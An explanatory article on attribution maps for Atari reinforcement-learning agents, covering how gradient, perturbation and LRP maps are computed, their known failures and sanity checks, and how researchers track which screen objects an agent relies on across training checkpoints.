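# Using attribution maps to monitor reinforcement-learning agents during training and to find play that differs from human play

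## Game-playing agents and why their scores do not show how they play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. The agent isn't told which action was right, and instead adjusts its behavior based on the reward it receives. Video games suit this kind of training because the score can serve as the reward, and the games of the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, have been a standard test for more than a decade. A score measures how well an agent plays but doesn't show what the agent relies on to do it, so researchers make attribution maps. An attribution map is a heatmap, usually laid over the game screen, that shows how much each part of the picture contributed to a decision.

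### Learning Breakout from the screen

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play Breakout and six other games from the pixels alone. Most later work followed their set-up.

At each step the agent receives an *observation*, the picture on the screen, and picks an *action*. Breakout allows four actions: do nothing, fire, move right and move left. An emulator, software that imitates the console, then advances the game and returns a *reward*, the change in the score. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action given an observation.

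Rewards in Breakout arrive late. A paddle move that saves the ball earns nothing when the agent makes it; the points come when the ball gets back up to the wall. So the agent does not chase the next reward but a weighted sum of all future ones, the *return*:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, for example, the reward for breaking a brick a hundred decisions from now counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. A hundred decisions take a little under seven seconds of play at fifteen decisions a second, a usual rate in these experiments.

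A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. An agent with good Q-values needs no other policy than to pick the action with the highest one. The network of Mnih and colleagues learned its Q-values by a simple bootstrapping rule. After each move from s to a new situation s′, training shifts the estimate Q(s, a) toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

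which is the reward that came plus the discounted value of the best action available next. During training the agent also makes some moves at random, all of them at first and one in ten later on, so that it stumbles on things its current estimates would never lead it to try.

Successive frames of a game look almost alike, and a network that trained on them in order would learn badly. If it currently favoured moving left, for example, its training data would come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored each transition (situation, action, reward, next situation) in a *replay memory* and drew training batches of 32 from it at random. The memory held the latest million frames, so the agent always trained partly on the play of earlier, less skilled versions of itself.

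They also clipped rewards during training, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so that they could use the same settings for every game. Atari's rules for Breakout give seven points for a red or orange brick, four for yellow or green and one for aqua or blue. An agent trained on clipped rewards receives the same reward for every brick, so it cannot distinguish them by value.

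Training runs for millions of frames, and the network changes greatly over that time. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, saved at one point during training. Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to compare the network at different stages.

### The standard input and network

An Atari frame is a colour picture 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Researchers usually convert it to greyscale, shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stack the four most recent frames into one block. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that stacking makes movement visible to the network. The input consists of 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224, brightness values. An attribution map of such an agent starts out as one score for each value, and researchers commonly add up the scores across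 the four frames to get a single picture.

The network is convolutional, meaning that its first layers slide small filters across the picture and respond to the same pattern wherever it turns up. Its usual form dates from 2015, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, still gives it in about twenty lines of code:

| Layer | What it contains | Size of the output |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, moving 4 pixels at a time | 32 maps of 20 × 20 |
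| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 64 maps of 9 × 9 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 64 maps of 7 × 7 |
| Fully connected | 512 units, each linked to all 3,136 values above | 512 values |
| Output | one unit per action | one Q-value per action |

The 2015 network sets negative values to zero after every layer except the last. The 2013 original was smaller, with two convolutional layers and 256 fully connected units. Both are tiny by today's standards, but the 2015 network still has about 1.7 million weights when set up for Breakout's four actions, and nobody can learn how it plays by reading them.

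The experiments repeatedly use three training algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network), the method just described, learns Q-values and takes the action with the highest one. A2C (advantage actor-critic) directly learns a policy, which gives a probability for each action. It also learns to estimate how good the current situation is, and uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also learns a policy and a value estimate but limits how far each update can move the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) makes the same distinction between DQN, which approximates the Q-function, and A3C, from which A2C was derived, which learns a policy and a value function jointly.

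The algorithms can use nearly the same network. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes a public collection of trained agents, used the 2015 layers for every algorithm and gave A2C an extra output for the value estimate. The outputs differ, so attribution maps of the agents show different things. A map of a DQN agent traces a Q-value back to the pixels, while a map of an A2C or PPO agent may trace either the preference for an action or the value estimate, and these two maps may look different.

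### The rules of four games

**Breakout.** The player has five lives and loses one whenever the ball gets past the paddle. The ball appears only after the player presses fire. The *Breakout* documentation from the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the emulator, warns that if an agent never presses fire, the game stays frozen forever and the agent gets no reward. The ball speeds up once it reaches the higher rows of bricks. A player who clears a narrow channel through the wall can send the ball through it, and the ball then scores repeatedly by bouncing between the ceiling and the top bricks. The player doesn't need to move the paddle while this happens.

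**Pong** is table tennis seen from above. The agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. According to Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the agent gains a point when the ball gets past its opponent and loses one when it misses the ball. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the agent's score can range from −21 to 21.

**Video Pinball.** The player has three balls and two flippers at the bottom of the table, and scores by hitting bumpers, spinners, targets and rollovers. Under Atari's rules, the player can also nudge the table to force the ball in a chosen direction, by holding down the red button and pushing the joystick. Too much nudging causes a tilt, after which the ball scores no more points and the player loses any extra balls. Hitting the rollover with the Atari logo four times earns one extra ball, which is shown by a large X at the bottom of the screen. The flippers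 are clearly meant to be the main control, but one well-known agent learned to play without using them.

**Ms. Pac-Man.** The player steers a character through a maze to eat dots while four ghosts chase it. The character loses a life if it touches a ghost. Eating one of a few larger pellets lets the character eat the ghosts for extra points for several seconds. Far more happens at once than in Breakout, so it is harder to guess what an agent is responding to.

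### What a score leaves out

Mnih and colleagues judged their agents by score, as nearly everyone has since. Their network averaged 168 points at Breakout, where a practised human player managed 31, and 20 at Pong, where the human managed −3. But they found the score a poor guide during training. A small change in the weights can lead the agent to quite different parts of the game, so the average score fluctuated and learning seemed to have stalled. They therefore collected a fixed set of game situations by playing at random before training began, then tracked the network's highest Q-value in each situation, averaged over the set. That curve rose smoothly. Attribution curves use the same method of testing a changing network on fixed frames. A rising Q-value, however, shows only that the network predicts more reward, not which parts of the picture the prediction depends on.

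Two agents can reach the same score by very different means. Atari games are an extreme case because the original games contain no chance, so the same moves always produce the same game. An agent can therefore score at the highest level by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*. An early Space Invaders program, which one group had bred by simulated evolution, came close to doing this. Mnih and colleagues compared its 1,145 points with their own network's best game of 1,075. They reported that the evolved program depended heavily on finding one fixed sequence of events that exploited the game, while their network had to cope with a random move one time in twenty (and averaged only 581 points). Newer versions of the emulator make pure memorising harder by repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever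 the agent has just chosen.

Random repeats do not address a subtler possibility, that an agent uses the screen but relies on the wrong part of it. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that toured Germany in the early 1900s as evidence of animal genius. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, gave him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with blinders. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He had been watching for a slight change in the questioner's posture as the taps neared the correct number, a cue the questioners did not know they were giving.

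Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the same thing in an image classifier's recognition of horses. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local textures of an image as a long list of statistics. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. The two were nearly level at picking out horses, with an average precision (a standard measure of how well a program ranks the right images above the wrong ones) of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier.

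The heatmaps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of the picture, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and no one had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the cue, as Pfungst had done. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified the picture as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from car to horse.

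A tag on one picture in five cannot account for all of an 80 per cent score. Many of the other horse pictures came from show-jumping events, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles. The benchmark did not reveal this because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags and hurdles. The problem is, if anything, worse for game-playing agents, because researchers usually test them in the same game they trained on. Any regularity that raises the score in training therefore also raises it in the test.

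### Attribution maps and the word "attention"

In the horse case, researchers formed a suspicion from the heatmap and proved it with an edited photograph. Attribution maps, also known as saliency maps, are used for the first of these steps. There are several ways to compute them, and the results disagree more than one might hope, but every method gives each pixel or feature of the input a number for its part in the network's output. This is much less than a full explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that an ideal explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no such explanation was available. If a map of a Breakout agent highlights the ball, the ball's pixels mattered to the output, but the map doesn't show whether the network used the ball's position, its direction or the mere fact that a ball was in play.

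The vocabulary of the field tends to hide this. Papers speak of an agent's "attention" or "focus", and Lapuschkin and colleagues go so far as to write that their Breakout model "is aware of the area where it tries to build the tunnel". What they measured was how much of the network's output a calculation assigned to that patch of pixels. "Attention" in this literature means reliance on an input, and it implies no awareness of any kind. (Nor does it have to do with the attention layers in the networks behind chatbots. The standard Atari network has none.)

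Researchers have used attribution maps with game agents in three main ways. The first is to track training by computing maps on the same frames at successive checkpoints and plotting how much the network relies on the ball, the paddle or some other object. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought such curves could help a developer correct a network's architecture early on. The second is to follow a trained agent through a single game, frame by frame. The same group argued that this makes an agent's strategy, and even its intentions, much easier to judge than watching it play. The third is to compare the maps with records of where human players look, hoping to find agents that win in ways no person would. The human records are also an imperfect guide, because an eye tracker records where a player's gaze falls, and people also use things they are not looking at directly.

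## How an attribution map is computed and whether it depends on what the network learned

Every attribution map starts from one number that the network computes for a frame, such as the Q-value of the chosen action. Studies of game agents mostly score the pixels in one of three ways. They calculate how the number would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, cover parts of the screen and rerun the network, or pass the number backward through the layers and divide it among the pixels. The three methods give different results, even on a network small enough to work through by hand.

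Take a network with two input pixels, two hidden neurons and one output. The first pixel, x₁, is white and has the value 1. The second, x₂, is grey and has the value 0.5. (Atari agents usually receive brightness on the same scale, with black at 0.) The network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2) = 2, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 3x_1 - x_2) = 2.5, \qquad Q = 2h_1 + 2h_2 = 9$$

and the problem is how much of the 9 to credit to each pixel.

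### Gradient maps

A gradient map gives each pixel the rate at which the output f rises when that pixel alone gets slightly brighter:

$$S_p = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p}$$

In the small network, brightening the white pixel raises Q at a rate of 2·1 + 2·3 = 8, and brightening the grey one raises it at a rate of 2·2 − 2·1 = 2. A single backward pass through an Atari network computes all 28,224 rates, so the method takes little computation. Each position on the screen has four rates, one for each stacked frame. Lapuschkin and colleagues squared these, added them up and took the square root, which gives one map but discards the signs.

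These rates measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, which is different from how much each pixel contributes to it. A black pixel adds nothing to the sums in the first layer, yet its rate may be large. A common variant therefore multiplies each rate by the pixel's value. Here the products are 8 and 1, which add up to the output. The products always do so in a network of this type with no constant (bias) terms.

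Gradient maps also tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by adding small random amounts ε to the input, computing the gradient for each noisy copy, and averaging:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x}$$

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used 20 noisy copies of each input in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tracked agents through training on four Atari games, a custom version of Pong and two simulated arm-movement tasks. They relied mainly on LRP and used gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation as cross-checks.

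### Perturbation maps

The simplest perturbation is to black out a pixel and measure how much Q changes. In the small network, setting the grey pixel to 0 lowers Q from 9 to 8, a change of 1, and setting the white pixel to 0 lowers it from 9 to 2, a change of 7.

On a game screen it matters what the researcher covers a region with. A grey square adds edges of its own, and the network may respond to those. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred the region instead. They also disliked gradient maps, because a gradient can point toward changes that have no physical meaning in the game. Their blurred frame is

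$$F_{\text{smudged}} = F + M \odot (B - F)$$

Here F is the current frame and B is a blurred copy of all of it. M is a soft round mask, strongest at the chosen position (i,j) and fading out over several pixels, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one smudge. If the smudge falls on the ball, the network has a less exact idea of where the ball is. The score for that position is

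$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

where π_u stands for the raw scores that the network gives the actions before it converts them to probabilities, I with the subscript 1:t is the sequence of frames up to time t, and I′ is the same sequence with the smudge in the latest frame. Greydanus and colleagues computed this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which on their 80 by 80 frames means 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

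Squaring makes large changes stand out. In the small network, the changes of 7 and 1 become 24.5 and 0.5, so the white pixel's score is 49 times the grey one's instead of seven times. Squaring also removes the sign, so the map does not show whether a region counted for or against an action.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts from the output itself and divides it up. The defining condition is conservation, which means that the relevance scores of all pixels add up to the output:

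$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The method enforces this one layer at a time. Each neuron j holds some relevance R_j and passes all of it down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to a measure q of how much each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

LRP is really a family of methods, because researchers can define q in several ways. The *alpha-beta rule* starts from the product z_ij of neuron i's value and the weight that links it to neuron j. It splits these products into positive parts, which raise neuron j, and negative parts, which lower it:

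$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^{+}} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^{-}} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Lapuschkin and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0 for their Atari agents, as did Beylier and colleagues for Atari and Pong. (The 2019 paper writes the second term with a plus sign, which makes no difference when β is 0.) This setting removes the negative parts and keeps only contributions that raised a neuron's activation.

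With this positive-only rule, the pass through the small network goes as follows.

1. The output of 9 is the sum of 4 from h₁ and 5 from h₂, so h₁ receives a relevance of 4 and h₂ a relevance of 5.
2. Both pixels contributed 1 to h₁, so its 4 splits into 2 for each.
3. The white pixel contributed 3 to h₂ and the grey pixel −0.5. The rule ignores the negative part, so all 5 goes to the white pixel.
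4. The white pixel ends with 7 and the grey pixel with 2, which add up to 9.

Now suppose the second pixel is black. The hidden neurons become 1 and 3, and the output becomes 8. The black pixel's value is 0, so its products are 0 and it receives nothing, whatever the weights are. On an Atari screen this would rule out most of the picture, including the gap that a ball has cut through the Breakout wall. Both groups therefore used another rule for the first layer, the *squared-weight rule*, which ignores pixel values altogether:

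$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

With it, the black pixel gets 2.2 of the 8. The drawback is that each first-layer neuron now spreads its relevance over its 8 by 8 patch of screen in a fixed pattern, regardless of what the patch contains.

With the second pixel grey again, the methods compare like this:

| Method | White pixel | Grey pixel | White pixel's share |
|---|---|---|---|
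| Gradient | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Masking, change in Q | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Masking, half the squared change | 24.5 | 0.5 | 98% |
| LRP, positive-only throughout | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| LRP, squared weights in the first layer | 5.3 | 3.7 | 59% |

All six methods rank the white pixel first, but its share of the relevance ranges from 59 to 98 per cent. A figure such as "60 per cent of relevance on the bricks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it, and such figures are comparable only within one method.

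### Which output the map explains

Lapuschkin and colleagues trace the Q-value of the action the agent chose. A Q-value combines how good the situation is regardless of the action with how much better this action is than the others. In a trained Breakout network, the second part is usually tiny because the Q-values of the four actions are nearly equal until a falling ball gets close enough for the next move to matter. On most frames, the map therefore mainly shows what makes the situation promising and shows little about why the agent chose that action.

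Greydanus and colleagues made separate policy and value maps for their agents, and the two generally marked very different regions. In Breakout, the trained agent's policy map concentrated on the ball and the paddle, while its value map marked the upper left corner of the wall, where the agent was tunnelling.

Beylier and colleagues run LRP in two stages, split at the hidden layer of 512 units just below the output. All four of their algorithms have this layer, and in A2C and PPO the policy and the value estimate share it. In the first stage, they run LRP from the output to the 512 units and keep the smallest set of units that holds 90 per cent of the relevance. In the second, they run it from each of those units down to the pixels and weight each unit's map by the relevance the unit received in the first stage. For a fixed frame, LRP is linear in the relevance it passes down, so the sum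 of the weighted maps equals an ordinary one-pass map minus the contribution of the dropped units.

The choice matters more for the study's other methods. The gradient and perturbation maps measure changes in the 512 hidden values, and their formulas do not use the output layer's weights. Such a map shows what the hidden layer responds to, whether or not it affects which action the agent chooses.

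SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) goes the other way and isolates what matters to one particular action. Puri, Verma and colleagues introduced it in *Explain Your Move* (2020) for agents that play chess, Go and Atari games. It is a perturbation method with a different score. The researcher first converts the Q-values into probabilities:

$$p(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

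The first ingredient is Δp, the drop in the probability of the chosen action when the researcher perturbs a feature. The second checks that the drop really concerns the chosen action. The researcher leaves that action out, converts the Q-values of the rest into probabilities in the same way, and measures how far these shift. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. With K = 1/(1 + D), the score is the harmonic mean of the two:

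$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose an agent gives "left" a Q-value of 5 and three other actions a Q-value of 4 each. Covering the score display lowers all four Q-values by 1, while covering the ball lowers only "left", from 5 to 4. A map that uses half the sum of squared changes scores the display 2 and the ball 0.5, so the display appears four times as important. SARFA scores the display 0, because covering it doesn't change the differences between the Q-values, and scores the ball about 0.37.

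### How the methods disagree on games

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated their Breakout analysis with gradient maps on the same six training runs. LRP put relevance on the ball, on the paddle and, later in training, on the tunnels at the sides of the wall. The gradient maps marked the general area around the ball more than the ball itself. They gave the tunnels no weight in any of the six networks, so they did not show the change in strategy that LRP had detected. According to the researchers, the gradient maps mark the area around the ball because a gradient peaks where the ball would have to be to change the Q-value most steeply, which is beside its actual position.

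The network may have used the tunnel even though it is missing from the attribution map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists saturation among their known failures. Where small changes to the input barely change the output, the gradient is close to zero even for an important feature. An open tunnel could easily be such a case, since making its pixels slightly brighter would not close it.

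LRP may err in the other direction, by giving a tunnel too much relevance. A Breakout brick is about four pixels wide on the shrunken screen, but the first layer's filters are eight pixels wide, and the squared-weight rule spreads relevance across the whole patch. Some of the relevance on a tunnel could therefore belong to the bricks next to it. The value maps of Greydanus and colleagues offer some independent support for LRP here, because they mark the same part of the wall with a method that has neither problem, though on a different agent.

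Beylier and colleagues compared all four methods on their custom Pong, with 50 trained agents for each of three versions of the game. LRP concentrated its relevance on the balls, paddles and score displays, while gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation each put more than 60 per cent on the background. The group took this as a reason to make LRP its main method. The concentration is convenient for measuring objects, but it is weak evidence that LRP is accurate. People expect an agent to use the ball and paddle, so a map that marks only those looks right, even though a network might well use the empty space between them.

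The other three methods also gave the agent's own score display a much larger share of the attribution than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues say this is probably due to blur, because some of the paddle's attribution spills onto the digits when the paddle moves near the top wall. In Breakout, SmoothGrad inflated the bricks' share for A2C and PPO agents compared with the other methods. The four methods agreed on the larger patterns. They all showed DQN and its close relative QR-DQN (which predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single average) relying heavily on the bricks, and they showed broadly the same order of changes during training.

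### Randomising the weights

A map can look convincing and still depend little on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training images' labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that reflects what a network has learned should give clearly different maps in both tests.

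They tried this on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient maps passed the test because they changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each layer, failed because it kept producing nearly the same picture. That picture resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and involves no training. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the code that had exaggerated the failure. In their own runs, though, the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed identical when they randomised the last layer.

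When the gradient was multiplied by the input, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the map's values almost at once, but the outline of the bird in a test photograph stayed visible as many more layers were randomised. The multiplication copies shapes from the input into the map, and this effect was strongest for images with a background of zeros, like the digits. Most of an Atari screen is also black, so such a map would show the ball, the paddle and the bricks even if the network's weights were random.

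Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later showed, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that sanity-check results depend on the test images. They built images containing two objects and trained one network to classify them by the first object and another by the second. On these images, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for an untrained network. This test gave no reason to prefer either method.

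Binder, Weber and colleagues, including several of LRP's developers, criticised the layer-by-layer test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). They argued that strongly active parts of the lower layers are likely to contribute strongly to the output even after random weights replace everything above them, so part of a correct map should stay the same. They also found that uninformative maps pass the test easily, because random noise differs from one map to the next.

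Huber, Limmer and André applied the test to game agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022), comparing five perturbation methods on deep Q-networks trained on four Atari games. Maps from the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the weights of the output layer. A plausible reason is that the method's score adds up the changes over all actions, and a random output layer turns the same changes in the hidden layers into a similar total. Huber and colleagues fixed this by making the score focus on one action, as SARFA does. They also found that explaining an agent's choice of action requires different methods from explaining its estimate of the situation.

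### The objection to positive-only LRP

Sixt and colleagues tested the alpha-beta rule, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, and found that its positive-only form loses information about the later layers. Their proof concerns products of matrices with no negative entries, but the small network illustrates the idea.

Under the positive-only rule, h₁ passes half its relevance to the white pixel and h₂ passes all of it, so the white pixel's share must lie between 50 and 100 per cent, whatever the output weights are. If another layer of two neurons is added above these, one might pass 60 per cent of its relevance to h₁ and 40 per cent to h₂, and the other 30 and 70 per cent. The white pixel then gets 70 per cent of the first neuron's relevance and 85 per cent of the second's, so the layers above can only move its share within that range. Each further layer averages again and narrows the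 range. Eventually, the top layers can change only the map's overall strength or sign, not which pixels stand out. Methods that also propagate negative contributions, such as gradient times input, avoid this because they do not reduce to repeated averaging.

To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues ran the backward pass twice for the same image, starting from random numbers instead of the real output, and compared the two maps. Nearly all the modified backward rules they tried reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on two large image classifiers, where 1 means the maps are identical except in strength. Positive-only LRP was among the fastest to converge. Its map of a picture containing a cat and a dog hardly changed when they computed it for the dog instead of the cat. Setting α to 2 and β to 1, which includes some negative evidence, did not solve the problem.

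Convergence happens over several layers, and the standard Atari network has only five layers with weights, compared with 16 in a large classifier such as VGG-16. Sixt and colleagues tested no game agents, but they did test a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on tiny colour photographs. The median similarity for positive-only LRP was still above 0.999999. The Atari network has just one convolutional layer fewer, so the objection very probably applies to it too. Using the squared-weight rule in the first layer does not avoid the problem, because its shares are never negative either.

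The convolutional layers limit this averaging because they mix only neighbouring positions. Each unit in the third convolutional layer covers a 36 by 36 patch of the 84 by 84 screen, so these layers cannot average the paddle at the bottom with the wall at the top. The fully connected hidden layer can, because each of its 512 units draws on the whole screen. An Atari agent's map therefore probably depends on the convolutional filters and on what the hidden layer as a whole responds to, but hardly at all on the output layer, where the network turns its hidden values into a preference for left or right.

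Beylier and colleagues partly answer this concern by computing the maps on a fixed set of frames throughout training, so any change in the curves must come from the network's weights and not from the images. The start of each curve also serves as a randomisation test, because the network is random at the start of training. In Breakout, relevance fell early in training on the bricks and the displayed score and rose on the ball and paddle, so the maps do distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. The curves cannot show which layers caused the change. If Sixt and colleagues are right, a curve mostly tracks how the lower layers learn to pick out objects, and it might stay flat if an agent changed only how it acted on those objects.

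The second part of the reply is that three methods the proof does not cover, gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation, gave similar patterns. This is weaker support than it could be, because in that study all three stop at the hidden layer and leave out the output layer by design. A direct check would be to randomise only the output layer of a trained agent and see whether the relevance on each object changes.

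Another remedy is to keep negative contributions in the fully connected layers and use the positive-only rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the later layers affected how strongly these maps highlighted each coarse region of the image, but not the fine detail. They counted that as a failure. Coarse regions might be enough for a study that only compares the ball with the paddle and the wall.

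*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a different reading of such maps, in which they represent the input information that the network uses in a decision rather than how much each input mattered. Under this reading, a bright ball in a Breakout map shows that information about the ball gets through the network, but does not necessarily show that the ball decided the move.

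### Maps that follow conspicuous shapes

A newer objection applies to more than one family of methods. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether attribution maps mark what a network has learned to use or just what stands out in the picture. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and laid a translucent watermark over some of them. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In a second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless as a clue. A third had no watermarks.

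The networks trained on the first set did use the watermark as a clue. Their score for telling cats from dogs (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative. But the maps gave the watermark about the same importance whether or not it had been useful in training. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance per pixel inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done for objects in Breakout. The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever set the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while its usefulness in training explained 2 or 3 per cent.

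The five methods included two forms of LRP, the alpha-beta rule and the epsilon rule, the second of which keeps negative contributions. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used the epsilon rule on the Fisher vector classifier when they found the source tag on the horse photographs. That finding holds because they also edited the photographs and the classifier's answer changed. The map alone would have been poor evidence, since it might have highlighted a tag in a corner whatever the classifier had learned. Clark and colleagues raise the same doubt about the Atari maps in the same paper, where the ball, paddle and bricks matter in the game but also contrast sharply with a plain background.

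Comparing networks on fixed frames does not fully answer this, because Clark and colleagues also showed the same test pictures to differently trained networks. The differences they did find could mislead. The watermark scored highest for networks trained without watermarks, so novelty can raise a score. However, novelty cannot explain the Breakout tunnel result, because the tunnel's relevance was low for early networks, which had seen few tunnels or none, and rose later.

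Games provide some direct evidence that attribution maps depend on what the network learned, and some that they don't. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their custom Pong, the ball received substantially more relevance even before training. The network had not yet learned anything about balls, so the increase was purely an effect of size.

Two other versions of the game look the same, with two balls on the screen, but reward the agent differently. In one, only the first ball earns points. In the other, the agent also gains a point each time it returns the second ball. All four methods assigned more relevance to the first ball for agents trained on the first version, and more to the second ball for agents trained on the other. Because the balls look the same in both versions, their conspicuousness cannot explain this reversal, so the maps must reflect something the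 agents learned.

Beylier and colleagues also swapped the balls' colours, and the preference stayed with the same ball. This test is weaker than it sounds because the swap barely changed the network's input. The agents see the game in greyscale, where the white ball has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow one about 226.

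## Measuring what the agent relies on from checkpoint to checkpoint

An attribution map covers one network and one frame. To follow an agent through training, researchers compute thousands of maps and reduce them to a few curves, one for each object on the screen. The procedure goes like this:

1. Train the agent and save a checkpoint at regular intervals.
2. Choose a set of game frames and keep it the same for every checkpoint.
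3. Mark which pixels of each frame belong to the ball, the paddle and so on.
4. Run every checkpoint on every frame and compute an attribution map each time.
5. Add up each map's scores over the pixels of each object, then average over the frames.
6. Plot each object's average against training time.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues measured what a Breakout agent relied on from checkpoint to checkpoint. They let a fully trained network play for 2,000 frames, then took 500 frames from the early part of the game and 500 from the late part. They gave the same 1,000 frames to every checkpoint, including checkpoints saved long before the agent could play.

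### Why every checkpoint gets the same frames

When every checkpoint is given the same frames, any change in a curve must come from the network. If each checkpoint were given frames from its own games, the curves would also reflect changes in the frames. An early Breakout agent soon loses the ball, so its frames show a nearly complete wall, while a trained agent's frames show many bricks missing. Relevance on the bricks could then fall during training just because fewer bricks were left.

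Fixed frames also let researchers measure a network's response to objects that would not appear in its own games. For example, an early network is very unlikely to open a tunnel through the wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted to know whether such a network would already respond to a tunnel shown to it before it could build one.

An early network, however, has never trained on anything like a late-game frame. It still computes Q-values for the frame, and LRP still divides them among the pixels, but training has had no chance to correct those values. If the tunnel gets little relevance at an early checkpoint, its pixels contributed little to a Q-value that is essentially a guess. The result doesn't show how the network handles frames from its own games. Frames from a skilled agent's game also leave out situations that are common in a beginner's play, such as a ball dropping past a badly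 placed paddle, so the curves would not reveal a fault that affected only those situations.

Beylier and colleagues (journal version 2026) used the same 50 frames for every checkpoint and every algorithm. They took three frames from each of ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents, and kept 50 of the 60. Sharing frames also had a practical benefit. In Space Invaders, an agent that settles into never shooting produces no frames with shots in them, so its own games would not include every type of object.

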